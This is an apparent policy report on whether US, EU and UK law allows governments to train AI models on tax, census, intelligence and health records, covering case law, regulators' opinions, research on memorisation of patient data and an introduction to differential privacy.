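Section 6103 of the tax code (26 U.S.C. 6103) makes tax returns confidential, along with almost everything else the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) records about a taxpayer. Its many exceptions each specify who may receive the information and for what purpose. IRS employees may use returns to administer taxes, and contractors may help them, so the IRS could already train a model to detect tax fraud. The Census Bureau may receive certain items for its statistics. None of the exceptions covers training a general-purpose AI model.

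Removing names can make health records shareable under HIPAA, but it does not do the same for tax returns. The tax statute excludes data in a form that cannot be linked to a particular taxpayer, but in *Church of Scientology v. IRS* (1987) the Supreme Court held that deleting the identifying details from a return does not remove the statute's protection from the rest. The IRS can therefore publish an average income for nurses in Ohio, but not hand over a million nurses' returns with the names blacked out.

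Taxpayers may consent to disclosure, and the recipient may then use the return only for the purpose the taxpayer agreed to. A taxpayer can sue over an unauthorised disclosure and collect at least $1,000 for each one without proving loss. If the government wrongly gave a developer the returns of ten million people, and all of them sued and won, it would owe at least $10 billion. It could defend itself by showing that it had misread the law in good faith.

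### Census answers and other statistics

Title 13 of the US Code allows individual census and survey answers to be used only for statistical purposes. Only sworn staff may see them, and the Census Bureau may not publish anything that identifies a person or a business. Outside researchers can take the same oath and work in secure centres, but their projects must benefit the bureau's statistical work.

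Old census forms are an exception. The National Archives opens them to the public after 72 years, and it released the 1950 forms in 2022. Anyone can then train on them, including private laboratories.

The Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA), which Congress passed in 2002 and re-enacted in 2018, similarly protects data that other agencies collect under a promise of confidentiality for statistics only. A statistical purpose means describing or analysing groups without identifying their members, and it includes developing methods for that work. Using a model to estimate how care homes respond to a higher minimum wage would therefore probably qualify, but using the same model and records to choose which home to inspect would not. Training a chatbot on survey answers to make it a better writer probably would not qualify either, because it does not describe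 any group.

Agencies have given their staff little guidance on this. brockwebb, an online guide to AI in federal statistics, points out that the formal policies of the National Center for Health Statistics do not cover a neural network trained to predict deaths from linked records. Lawyers at the Bureau of Economic Analysis have worked out what "identifiable form" means for a table but have not had to do so for a model's weights.

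### Americans in intelligence files

Classification limits who may see intelligence, but other rules protect the Americans who appear in it. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) covers wiretaps and searches that involve Americans or communications inside the country. It requires court approval and "minimisation", which limits how long agencies keep Americans' information and who they share it with. Executive Order 12333, first issued in 1981, covers intelligence collection more broadly, through rules the Attorney General approves for each agency.

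Feldman (2026) points out in *The Collection Fallacy* that people can sue over breaches of FISA but not of the executive order. Agencies still have to obey the order, but breaches of it are mostly left to internal oversight.

In November 2024 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the intelligence agencies, issued interim guidance on AI models. Under the guidance, an agency that buys a finished model does not "collect" the personal data in its training set, provided the agency cannot access that data in its original form. But an agency that trains a model on protected information about Americans must follow the usual rules on using, searching, keeping and sharing it. If the information came from FISA surveillance, the agency must also consult the Justice Department and the Director's office first.

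Feldman argues that these rules make no sense for a model. Under the Defense Department's version, analysts may keep unevaluated information about Americans for at most five years. If an agency trained a model on its last five years of unevaluated messages, the oldest would reach that limit the next day. On the strict reading, the agency would then have to discard or retrain the model, because nobody can reliably remove a single message from the weights. If each prompt counted as a search, analysts would also have to write a justification before asking the model about such material.

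The guidance probably restricts agencies less than Feldman suggests, since the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the Pentagon pursued their training plans after it came out. Images of foreign missile launchers and reports on foreign armies mostly contain nothing about Americans. The restrictions matter far more for phone calls and messages, which often involve an American. They would therefore complicate American work on speech in foreign dialects, one of the more promising uses of secret data.

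### Is training a use or a disclosure?

Congress wrote nearly all of these laws with files and databases in mind. A clerk uses a file by reading it and discloses it by handing it to someone else. But during training, a record can change a model's weights without anyone seeing the record.

In 2000 the Department of Health and Human Services wrote that "use" under HIPAA means using the product of computer processing, not the processing itself. That reading favours developers because a training run might not count as a use, though running the finished model arguably would, since its weights are a product of the processing. Davis Wright Tremaine's article also cites later guidance on ransomware, under which malicious software that encrypts patient records "discloses" them even if no human reads them. The firm treats training as a use that needs permission, which is the safer course.

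Under the Privacy Act, much depends on whose computers run the AI model. In *Using AI to Improve the Government*, Frazier (2025) argues that entering personal records into a company's AI system is probably disclosure, because the company gains access to them. Frazier considers the question less clear-cut if the model runs on the agency's own machines. Courts have read "disclosure" broadly. The Department of Justice's *Overview of the Privacy Act of 1974* (2004) describes the *Pilon* case, in which the department sent a protected record to a former employee who had already seen it at work, and the appeals court still counted this as disclosure.

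A related dispute is whether the finished model contains the records. *LLMs Are Not Databases*, a brief from the International Center for Law & Economics, argues that it does not, since weights that merely reflect patterns are not records, and that US law generally punishes the release of identifiable information. The brief leaves aside whether the training was lawful. It cites a study in which researchers produced more than 600,000 outputs from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and confirmed 604 passages copied word for word from the training data, about 0.1 per cent.

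That figure comes from web text, and government records may be riskier. ICLE itself reports that models reproduce phone numbers, addresses and other formulaic text more readily than ordinary prose, and that repetition is the best predictor of copying. Forms contain a lot of formulaic text, and training can repeat it many times, as when Epic trained Comet-L on the same patient records about 11 times. Even a low rate of copying could expose many people. If a model trained on the records of 26 million patients could reproduce a diagnosis for one in 10,000, it would expose 2,600 people.

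A correct answer about someone does not prove that the model has retained that person's record. Suppose a model, given a veteran's name, age and town, answers that the veteran has diabetes. It may have learned only that diabetes is common at that age. A court could ask for the same test on a model trained without that veteran's file. If only the first model answers correctly, and this happens with many patients, then someone can recover information from the records through the model trained on them.

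The legal treatment of model weights trained on government records could differ from one statute to another. The Privacy Act covers a group of records only if the agency actually retrieves information from it by name or identifier. If staff use a model only to forecast demand for hospital beds, the Act may not cover its weights. Releasing the weights to people who could extract a patient's file would still closely resemble disclosing the original record. The cautious assumption is that weights trained on tax returns remain secret. No American court appears to have decided any of these points.

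### Disputes over pooled records

The court cases closest to this question concern people gaining access to federal records. *Executive Order 14243* (Trump, 2025), issued on 20 March 2025, directed agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers" to sharing data in order to find waste and fraud. Designated officials were to have full and prompt access to unclassified records, as far as the law allows. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so the protections in the Privacy Act and section 6103 stayed in force. The Project On Government Oversight argued that the order served deportation more than efficiency and went against good security practice.

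The widest-ranging dispute involves Social Security. Three organisations sued after the Social Security Administration gave its records to staff of DOGE, Elon Musk's cost-cutting group. A judge blocked the access, but the Supreme Court suspended that order. In January 2026 the government admitted that it had given the court false information. DOGE staff had shared data through an unapproved outside server for ten days in March 2025, and the agency could not tell what they had shared or whether the data still existed, according to Michigan Public's *The Trump administration admits even more ways DOGE accessed sensitive personal data* (2026). Team members had also signed an agreement with a political group that wanted to overturn election results, according to AFSCME's *Motion for Discovery* (2026).

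In April 2026 the full Fourth Circuit Court of Appeals threw out the original block, partly because money or a later order might still remedy the harm. But it also held that access could injure people enough for them to sue, even if nobody misused the data. It compared such access to going through someone's wallet (The Volokh Conspiracy's *DOGE, the Social Security Administration, and How Inferior Courts Should Treat* (2026)). The trial judge then allowed the plaintiffs to demand documents and testimony. The government argued that the case was moot because the agency no longer had a DOGE team, but on 26 June the judge refused to withdraw or suspend the order allowing those demands (*AFSCME v. Social Security Administration* (Hollander, 2026)).

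The government lost another case more clearly on 8 September 2026, when an appeals court in Washington upheld a ban on the IRS giving taxpayers' addresses to immigration authorities. *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules* (Raymond, 2026) reports that the immigration agency had asked about as many as 1.28 million people and received 47,289 records before a judge intervened. The tax code requires a request to include the taxpayer's address, but the IRS had accepted any five- or nine-digit number in the address field. The court objected that the system processed millions of records without checking any individual request.

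On 20 October a federal court in New York ruled that the Office of Personnel Management broke the Privacy Act when it gave DOGE access to millions of federal employees' records. The court found that the agency violated both the disclosure rule and the duty to keep records secure, and will decide on a remedy later (Trujillo, 2026, *Victory! Court Rules OPM Data Disclosure to DOGE Is Unlawful*). Trujillo works for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which backed the plaintiffs.

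None of these rulings is about training, but they would affect a training project. Engineers usually need access to the data, and under the Fourth Circuit's reasoning people could sue over that access before any model existed. Stopping the project in time would be harder. The personnel records ruling came 21 months after the access began, and most training runs are far shorter than that. A court might then have to decide whether to order the government to delete a finished model. The Federal Trade Commission has made companies delete models, including the photo app Everalbum in 2021, but no court seems to have ordered a federal agency to do so.

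### Veterans' health records joined to tax data

A federal project might try to predict which veterans will lose their income after an illness, so that the Department of Veterans Affairs can offer help early. The project would need health records and tax returns for the same people.

| Step | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| The department trains a model on its own records to improve its own care | Lawful now |
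| The department gives de-identified records to a developer | Lawful now |
| The department gives identifiable records to researchers at another agency | Needs a waiver from a privacy board and a published routine use |
| The IRS gives those researchers the veterans' returns | Needs Congress, or each veteran's consent |
| The Census Bureau joins the two sets of records for statistics | Possible for an approved project, with a waiver for the health records |
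| Clinics use a model trained on the joined records | Probably needs Congress |

De-identified health records are the easiest to get, but nobody can match them to tax returns person by person. The two agencies might try to match them by replacing each Social Security number with the same secret code. Safe Harbor forbids codes derived from a patient's own details, so the department would need an expert to certify that the records are de-identified. Even with the code, the IRS would still be handing over return information.

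Another law, 38 U.S.C. 7332, gives extra protection to Department of Veterans Affairs records of addiction treatment, HIV and sickle cell anaemia. Researchers may use these records but may not identify patients in any report, and a model whose output could identify a patient might break that rule.

Asking for consent would avoid the tax problem. The department's Million Veteran Program has more than a million volunteers for genetic research, and the project could ask them to release their tax returns too. But volunteers may be unrepresentative, as they are in UK Biobank, so a model trained on their data could miss the people who most need help.

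The Census Bureau offers the best route under current law. It can already receive some tax items, and the Privacy Act allows other agencies to send it records for its surveys and related work. Sworn researchers could then study how illness affects veterans' incomes and publish results for groups. They could probably also train a model inside the bureau for the same statistical purpose. Using that model on a particular patient in a clinic would be harder, because the bureau may release its data only for statistics and the weights might still count as tax information. The clinic could use the published findings, but they would lack much of the detail that made the records worth joining.

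### Whether to change the law

Some advocates think agencies could do much more without new legislation. *The Data Crunch* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, proposes a US Data Accelerator where the government and private partners would prepare federal data for AI, and says existing laws could support it. This is largely right for weather, materials and other data that isn't about people, because the privacy statutes don't apply to it. The veterans' department could also do far more training on its own records without needing a waiver. The main obstacles in these cases are money, preparation and official caution. But the accelerator would also give the data to private developers, so a public project would gain no edge from it.

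Feldman wants intelligence agencies' models to be exempt from rules written for databases if they pass tests for memorisation and filter personal details from their answers. This would remove the absurdity of the five-year limit, but it depends on tests that can find what a model has memorised. It would also protect Americans by restricting what appears in a model's answers rather than what agencies may learn about them, and an agency could still learn a great deal from patterns that don't name anyone.

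Privacy groups want tighter limits. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) wants to narrow the Privacy Act's exceptions and add rules for new technology. The Center for American Progress points out that agencies have no enforceable duty to review old records and delete those they no longer need. Storing more records in one place also makes a breach worse. A breach at the Office of Personnel Management, disclosed in 2015, affected more than 22 million people, according to a court opinion published by FindLaw.

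Legal limits on how data can be used also protect its quality. People give the IRS their addresses and tell doctors about their drug use partly because the law restricts who else may find out. If immigrants stop filing returns because the IRS might pass on their addresses, the tax data will no longer cover them, and a model trained on it will misjudge the towns where they live. A project that breaks confidentiality once may get a large training set but make later ones worse. This damage is hard to measure because people who avoid a form leave no record of why.

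Congress could make a narrow exception for one project and keep the general ban. Section 6103 already contains a similar exception, which lets the Congressional Budget Office receive only the tax information it needs to build long-term models of Social Security and Medicare.

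## What does British and European law allow?

Unlike the United States, the European Union has one general privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has covered almost all personal data since 2018. Britain kept its own version when it left the EU. Both laws regulate any "processing" of personal data, a term broad enough to include training a model. The American question of whether training is a use or a disclosure therefore matters much less in Europe, where the main issue is whether the body doing the training has a good enough reason.

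The GDPR covers only data that someone could trace to a living person, so it does not apply to weather archives, materials data or records of people who died long ago.

### What a public body needs

Anyone who processes personal data needs one of six lawful bases. Companies that train on web pages usually rely on "legitimate interest", which requires no consent but obliges them to weigh their interest against the rights of the people in the data. Public authorities cannot use this basis for their official tasks, so they mostly rely on "public task", which must rest on a national or EU law. A tax authority that trains a model to find fraud can rely on its duty to collect tax, but it would struggle to find a law that covers building a chatbot. A parliament could pass such a law, within the limits of fundamental rights, whereas a company cannot create its own legal basis.

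Using health data requires a further justification, because the GDPR bans the processing of data about health, genes, religion, ethnic origin and a few other matters unless an exception applies. The exceptions include explicit consent, the running of health services, and scientific research under a law with suitable safeguards. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that if an organisation collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the ban. A ministry that wanted to train on a million benefits letters, some of which mention depression, would therefore need an exception for the whole set unless it could separate those letters out.

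Under the rule of purpose limitation, a body may reuse data only for purposes compatible with the original one. The GDPR treats research, statistics and public archiving as compatible if the body takes proper precautions, so the research exemption is the most promising route for a public AI project. It covers technological development and privately funded work as well as university science, but it doesn't extend to a service built on the research. If researchers train a model on hospital records and a ministry then offers it to the public, the ministry needs a new justification for any personal data still in the model. Researchers must also use no more identifiable data than their purpose requires, which is hard to reconcile with pretraining, where developers usually want as much data as they can get.

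Intelligence agencies are mostly outside these rules, because the EU treaties leave national security to each member state. A French agency that trains on intercepted calls must obey French law and the European Convention on Human Rights, but not the GDPR. But the Court of Justice held in 2020 that EU law still applies when a government orders phone companies to keep or hand over customers' data for security reasons. Britain has a separate, looser data protection regime for its intelligence services. In 2024 Parliament relaxed the rules on bulk datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy, a change the agencies had sought partly so that they could train models.

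### When is a trained model personal data?

If a model's weights contain personal data, the GDPR still applies whenever someone runs, copies or exports the model. In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection regulator argued that language models store no personal data, because they hold only fragments of words and the relations between them. Five months later the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, rejected the view that this is always true.

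Under the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), regulators must judge case by case whether a model is anonymous. A model qualifies only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about people in the training set from the weights, or that a user could obtain such data through queries, deliberately or by accident. Regulators must consider every method that someone is reasonably likely to use to get the data. The opinion sets no numerical threshold, and the developer must supply evidence that the model is anonymous.

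A model that forecasts demand for hospital beds could well pass the anonymity test. The board holds that a model designed to provide personal data from its training set is never anonymous, which rules out a model built to answer questions about named taxpayers. Cases between these two are harder to judge. For example, a model that never prints a patient's record may still reveal, through its unusual confidence about one medical history, that the patient was in the training set, and the board counts such inference as a risk too. Releasing the weights makes the test harder to pass, because attackers can then study the model for as long as they like.

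The board also considered what happens when a developer trains a model unlawfully:

- If the model still contains personal data and the same organisation runs it, regulators decide case by case whether the original breach makes the later use unlawful too.
- If another organisation runs it, regulators ask whether that organisation properly checked how the developer had trained it.
- If the developer has made the model truly anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to running it, and the original breach should not affect its later use.

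Despite the last rule, regulators can still punish a developer for the training itself if it anonymises only afterwards, and they can order it to delete the dataset or the model.

The EDPB expressly left out the special protection for health data and the rules on reusing data for a new purpose, both of which matter a great deal to a public project. In September 2025 the Court of Justice addressed a separate question, whether coded data is personal. The Single Resolution Board, an EU banking agency, had sent people's comments to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names. The court held that such data can be personal for the agency that keeps the key but not for a recipient that has no reasonable means of identifying anyone.

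A public laboratory that receives coded health records might therefore argue that the GDPR doesn't apply to it, but this would be difficult if the records are detailed. Few people in a country gave birth on one known date and broke a hip on another, so a long medical history can identify a patient without a name.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to make AI training easier through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. It would have listed AI training in the GDPR as a possible legitimate interest, narrowed the definition of personal data and widened the definition of scientific research. Member states dropped the wider definition of research in their first draft, according to *The Digital Omnibus* by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. In their second draft, in April 2026, they also rejected the AI clause (Agence Europe's *EU Council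 definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*).

On 21 October 2026 the member states agreed a negotiating position that restores the clause, as the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that they kept the existing definition of personal data. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's text, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and only then can it negotiate with the Council.

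People disagree about how far the clause goes. noyb's *AI* (2026), from an Austrian privacy group, calls it "digital expropriation" and argues that it would make almost any processing lawful if done in the context of AI. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, reads it more narrowly, arguing that a company would still have to weigh its interest against people's rights and that people could still object. The narrower reading seems closer to the text, since the clause relies on the existing legitimate-interest rule, which requires that weighing. But noyb has a point that regulators would find it harder to refuse a purpose that the law names.

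Either way, the clause would do little for a public project. Public authorities cannot rely on legitimate interest for their official tasks, so it would mainly benefit private developers. The text's exception for sensitive data would not open up health archives either because, according to Cornelißen, it covers health data only if it ends up in a training set by accident. A developer that finds such data must delete it or, if that is technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers.

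The Council's new rule on coded data could help more. It follows the Court of Justice in treating coded records as non-personal for an outside recipient that cannot identify anyone from them. But a contractor training a model on a hospital's behalf would still be subject to the GDPR, so a health service could not avoid the law by hiring one.

### The European Health Data Space

The EU's European Health Data Space regulation requires hospitals, insurers, researchers, device makers and other holders of health data to supply it to approved users, who can include AI developers. It came into force in March 2025, but EU Monitor's *Regulation 2025/327* (2025) lists further dates in 2027 and 2029. Most of the rules on research access start to apply in March 2029, and those for genetic and clinical trial data follow in 2031.

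Each EU country must set up at least one health data access body to decide who may use the data. Any person or organisation can apply, according to the adopted text in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)197* (2025). Applicants must explain what they want to do, who will benefit, which records they need and why anonymous data would not be enough. They must also describe the software and computing power they need. One application can cover several countries.

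The European Health Data Space Regulation allows the use of health data to train AI. Law firm A&O Shearman's *European Health Data Space Regulation sets requirements for electronic health record systems* lists the training and testing of algorithms and AI systems under scientific research. The research must relate to health or care, so a model that predicts strokes qualifies, but a general chatbot probably does not. The regulation also forbids using the data for advertising, unfair decisions about insurance or jobs, and the development of weapons.

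An applicant could wait a long time for the data, even if everyone kept to the deadlines.

| Step | Normal limit | With extensions |
|---|---|---|
| The access body decides on a complete application | 3 months | 6 months |
| The hospital or other holder supplies the data | 3 months | 6 months |
| The access body makes the data available | 2 months | Longer if it says so |
| Total | 8 months | At least 14 months |

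Public health authorities get a faster decision, but only for public health, policy and statistics, not for training AI as research.

Approved users work inside a secure processing environment, the EU's version of a secure data environment. They see anonymous records if those are good enough for the purpose, and otherwise coded ones, for which only the access body or a trusted third party holds the key. They may take out only non-personal data, and the access body must review what they ask to download (Official Journal of the EU, 2025). An official can check a table of averages in minutes but can't check a model's four billion weights by eye, so the decision will depend on the results of attacks that try to extract patients' data from the model, and on the EDPB's test. A user who takes out personal data faces a fine of up to €20 million or, for a company, 4 per cent of worldwide turnover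 if that is higher.

Patients can opt out without giving a reason and can later change their minds. Opting out does not affect permits that an access body has already issued. A permit can last ten years, with one extension of up to ten more, so a project that got its permit in 2030 could still be using a patient's records in 2050 even if the patient opted out in 2031. Countries may allow public health bodies, or organisations working for public authorities, to use the records of people who have opted out, but only if the need is important and the data cannot be obtained by other means.

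The regulation does little to give a public project exclusive data. Private laboratories can apply for the same records for the same research, and the fees must not restrict competition. Users must also publish their results, in anonymous form, within 18 months of finishing. It is unclear whether "results" would include a model's weights or only a description of the findings. But the regulation leaves in place national laws that give public bodies access to health data for their own tasks. A government could therefore still arrange exclusive access outside the European system.

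### Patients' confidentiality in Britain

British data protection law is close to the GDPR, but patient records also fall under a duty of confidence, which a project could breach even if it met every condition of the GDPR. The duty comes from court rulings and requires doctors to keep secret what they learn from patients. Patients are assumed to agree to sharing for their own care, as when a family doctor writes to a surgeon. To share records for any other purpose, a hospital generally needs explicit consent, a legal power or an overriding public interest.

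In England and Wales, section 251 of the NHS Act 2006 can let researchers use identifiable patient records without consent. A research team applies to the Health Research Authority, which takes advice from the independent Confidentiality Advisory Group. The team must have a medical purpose and show that it could not practicably ask patients for consent or work with anonymous data. It must also reduce its use of identifiable data over time. A team building a model to predict kidney failure could meet these conditions, but one building a general-purpose model probably could not, because improving a chatbot is not a medical purpose.

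England's national data opt-out lets patients refuse the use of their confidential information for research and planning, and roughly one in twenty has opted out. It generally applies to projects with section 251 support, but not to data the NHS has already made anonymous, so an opted-out patient's data may still be used to train a model. Patients can also register a separate opt-out with their family doctor, which stops identifiable records from leaving the practice for purposes other than care. Professional trust can matter as much as these formal rules. NHS England paused the Foresight model because doctors objected to it.

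### The Royal Free and DeepMind

The best-known British ruling on patient data and an AI company concerned Streams, a DeepMind app that warned doctors of sudden kidney damage. In 2015 the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, began sending DeepMind identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients, which DeepMind used to test the app. Streams applied a fixed NHS formula to blood tests and did not use machine learning.

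The trust argued that the transfer was part of patients' care, so it could assume their consent. The National Data Guardian, who advises the government on patient confidentiality, disagreed. The trust had transferred the data to check that the Streams app worked safely, before doctors were treating anyone with it. Patients who had come in for a broken wrist or an abortion would not have expected a technology company to receive their records for this.

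In July 2017 the Information Commissioner ruled that the trust had broken data protection law. The trust had not properly told patients about the use of their records, so they had no real chance to object. It had not shown that testing the app required 1.6 million records, and its agreement with DeepMind did not control the use of the data tightly enough. The Commissioner imposed no fine, but required the trust to establish a lawful basis for any future tests, assess the privacy risks and commission an independent audit. The trust could keep using Streams for patients.

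The amount of data used to train a model is harder to justify than the amount used to test one. A test needs enough cases to show that a product works, and a statistician can often calculate how many. Training has no clear point at which to stop adding records, because more usually help a little. A public project would need to explain why the ten-millionth record is necessary. It could do this by training small models on increasingly large samples and showing that accuracy is still rising, especially for rare diseases.

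Patients got no compensation. One of them sued Google and DeepMind on behalf of all 1.6 million, but the Court of Appeal upheld the dismissal of the claim in December 2024. The claim failed because each patient's expectation of privacy depended on individual facts, such as how sensitive the record was and what the patient had already made public. A British government that misused records would therefore face less risk from mass claims than an American one that leaked tax returns.

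### The 2025 Act and the National Data Library

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 makes research somewhat easier. Its definition of scientific research covers any research that can reasonably be described as scientific, whether public or private, commercial or not. People can consent to a broad area of research when its exact purposes are not yet clear. The main data protection changes took effect in early 2026. The Act also lets the government impose common technical standards on health software suppliers, which should make future records easier to combine.

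British law maintains a duty of confidence and sets separate rules for different kinds of record. An official who wrongly discloses a person's tax data can go to prison for up to two years. The Digital Economy Act 2017 lets most public bodies, including the tax authority, share de-identified data with accredited researchers for approved projects, but this power does not cover health services. A project to predict which patients will lose their income after an illness would therefore need one legal route for health data and another for income data, much as in the United States.

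The government has promised a National Data Library to make public data easier to find and use. Labour put it in its 2024 manifesto, and the 2025 spending review gave it about £100 million. The plans that the government set out up to early 2026 described better catalogues, common standards and quicker access to data that departments would continue to hold, rather than one central store. Those plans did not give the library a power to override confidentiality, so each dataset would keep its existing legal restrictions. The library could still help with readiness by making it easier for researchers to find data they can lawfully use. But it is meant to serve businesses and outside researchers as well as the state, so it would not make the data exclusive.

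### A joint project of several states

Several governments could pool their archives to cover more patients, languages and rare cases than any of them does alone. Personal data can move between EU countries, although each country may add its own conditions for health and genetic data. EU law, as published in the Official Journal, also lets the Commission run a secure environment for records from several member states.

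Moving data outside the EU is harder. The GDPR allows it freely only if the Commission has found the other country's protection adequate. The Commission has found Britain's adequate, and in December 2025 it renewed that decision for six years. The American arrangement covers only companies that sign up to it, and the Canadian one covers only commercial organisations, so government laboratories in either country would need another legal safeguard, such as a binding agreement between public authorities. Regulators treat remote access as a transfer, so the same rules apply when a scientist in Tennessee views European records. Britain could not easily join the European Health Data Space, because countries outside the EU can take part only from 2035, and only if they give EU users equivalent access to their own data.

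Differences between countries' opt-out rules could also distort the model. Suppose a disease affects 1 per cent of people in each of two countries. One allows no opt-outs, while in the other 20 per cent of patients with the disease opt out, perhaps because it carries a stigma, as do 5 per cent of everyone else. The disease then appears in only 0.84 per cent of the second country's records, and a model trained on both countries' records would underestimate how common the disease is there by about a sixth. Researchers could correct for this if they knew who had opted out, but the opt-out exists partly to keep such people's details from them.

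The partners could instead keep the records in their own countries and move only the weights. The GDPR does not restrict the export of a model that is anonymous by the EDPB's test, so the weights may cross a border that the records may not if the developer can show that the records cannot be recovered from them. Techniques such as differential privacy are meant to help developers show this. If the model is not anonymous, sending the weights abroad is a transfer of personal data about everyone whose details someone could recover, and it needs the same protection as sending the records. The health data regulation also lets the Commission set conditions on exporting even anonymous health data if people abroad might re-identify it.

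Courts disagree about a similar question in copyright law, whether a model's weights contain copies of its training data. In November 2025 the High Court in London held that Stability AI's image model was not an infringing copy of the photographs used to train it, because its weights did not store them. A week later a court in Munich held that OpenAI's models contained song lyrics that they could reproduce. Neither ruling decides what counts as personal data, but they show that partners in a joint project could reach opposite conclusions about the same kind of weights.

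A public project would also face more regulators than a private one. A company that operates across the EU usually deals mainly with the regulator in the country where it is headquartered. That arrangement does not apply to public authorities carrying out their official tasks, so each national regulator would supervise its own government's part. With federated learning, the method behind the US weapons laboratories' Chandler model, five countries that exchanged weights 200 times would make 1,000 exports, each of which might contain personal data. No regulator could examine them one by one, so the partners would have to agree on an automatic test before training began.

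## Can sensitive data be used without exposing it, and what does that cost in capability?

Before a government sends a trained model abroad or publishes its weights, it needs to know whether anyone could extract personal records from the model. Researchers have started to measure this in models trained on health records. Their results range from almost no leakage to copied text in nearly every answer, depending on the kind of record, the model and what the attacker already knows.

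### What models memorise from health records

The highest rates come from doctors' notes. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) continued the pretraining of Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion weights, on 378,035 notes about 26,948 patients of American family doctors. They left the names in and trained on the notes three times. Posing as attackers, they then had the model write a note about a particular patient and searched it for runs of at least 30 tokens that matched the patient's real notes.

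An attacker who knew only public facts, such as a patient's age, occupation and number of children, learned almost nothing. An attacker with the details on an appointment reminder (name, date of birth, doctor, clinic and latest visit) learned far more. In that case, 95.9 per cent of the model's notes contained text copied from the patient's real notes, drawn from an average of 2.81 of them. The model's mentions of HIV distinguished patients who had it from those who did not with an AUROC of 82 per cent (guessing would score 50), and the figure for abortion was 91 per cent. For similar patients outside the training data, the HIV score was 32 points lower, no better than guessing.

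This is close to a worst case. Every patient in the training set had at least one sensitive diagnosis, and the model had no post-training that might have taught it to refuse. Also, 36 per cent of the copied tokens were stock phrases, such as lists of symptoms the patient did not have.

Doctors often paste old notes into new ones, so a model may train on the same sensitive sentence many times. Deleting exact duplicates would not solve this. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) found in *The mosaic memory of large language models* that an altered copy can contribute up to 0.8 times as much to memorisation as an exact one, and that standard clean-up leaves altered copies in place.

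Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, measured both how much training on patient records improved a model and how much of the records it leaked. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model on 10,000 hospital records, which raised the accuracy of its first-choice diagnosis from 48.6 to 54.8 per cent. In 10,000 outputs, the model also reproduced 3,192 names, dates, ages and places from the records. In a second model, copying had risen sharply by the third or fourth pass through the data, while diagnoses kept improving until the seventh. Stopping early enough to avoid most of the copying would therefore have left its diagnoses less accurate.

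Removing names before training only partly protects sensitive data. When Li and colleagues checked 200 outputs by hand, they found 30 identifying details that their detection software had missed. They also found 98 other sensitive items, such as family relationships and histories of drug use, that fall outside the standard definition of identifying information.

Models of coded records seem to memorise much less. In *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the hospital records of 228,508 patients and added a random label, A or B, to the end of each record. Because the labels were random, the model could do better than chance only by memorising them. It scored 54.9 per cent for patients in the training data and 50.0 per cent for others. A model that the team deliberately overtrained on 1,000 patients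 recovered the labels almost perfectly, so the test can detect strong memorisation. But the main model had only 49.5 million weights, and a larger one might memorise more.

### Which patients are most exposed

A low average privacy risk can hide a serious risk to a few people. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) studies membership inference, in which an attacker tries to work out whether a particular person's data was used to train a model. If the model was trained only on cancer patients, a successful attack reveals that the person has cancer. The attack works because models tend to be slightly more confident about records they were trained on.

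For each of seven medical datasets, the team trained 200 models on random subsets of the patients and compared the models' confidence about each record when it was in the training data and when it was not. On average the attack did little better than guessing, but for a few patients it worked almost every time. The risk grew with model size. No patients were this exposed with a small model trained on skin photographs, but a tenth were with a much larger and more accurate one.

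Patients who differ from the majority tend to be easier to pick out. In a set of emergency department records, patients on Medicaid, the US insurance programme for people with low incomes, were more than twice as common among the most exposed 1 per cent of records as in the whole dataset. Black patients were 31 per cent more common in that group, and cancer patients were 18 per cent more common. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) recommends separate checks for people with rare diagnoses and for those over 85, because a leaked detail is easier to trace to someone in a small group.

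Memorisation can also harm patients even when nobody attacks the model. According to *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026), training on a patient's old records shifts the model's predictions about that patient's future records, even after the patient's health has changed. A model that has in effect learned to recognise someone with healthy lungs might miss a tumour on their next scan.

### Differential privacy

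Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change a trained model. Let M be the training program, including its random choices, D a dataset, and D′ the same dataset with one record added or removed. For every set S of possible trained models:

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

One record can make any result at most e^ε times as likely, apart from a tiny allowance, δ. If both ε and δ were zero, no record could affect the model, so the model could learn nothing from the data. At ε = 2, the factor is about 7.4. Leaving δ aside, an attacker who starts out 50 per cent sure that a record was in the training data can end up at most 88 per cent sure, and one who starts at 1 per cent can reach only 7 per cent. These limits hold for every attack, including those not yet invented.

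The usual training method has three parts:

1. **Clip each example's gradient.** A gradient is a list of numbers that tells the program how to adjust each weight. If the list's overall length exceeds a limit, the program shrinks it. With a limit of 1, the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). No single example can then pull the weights very far.
2. **Add noise.** The program adds up the clipped gradients of a batch of examples, adds a random amount to each number, divides by the size of the batch and adjusts the weights.
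3. **Count the privacy spent.** Every step reveals a little more about the data. An accounting program works out the total over the whole run, and the developer chooses the amount of noise so that the total stays within ε.

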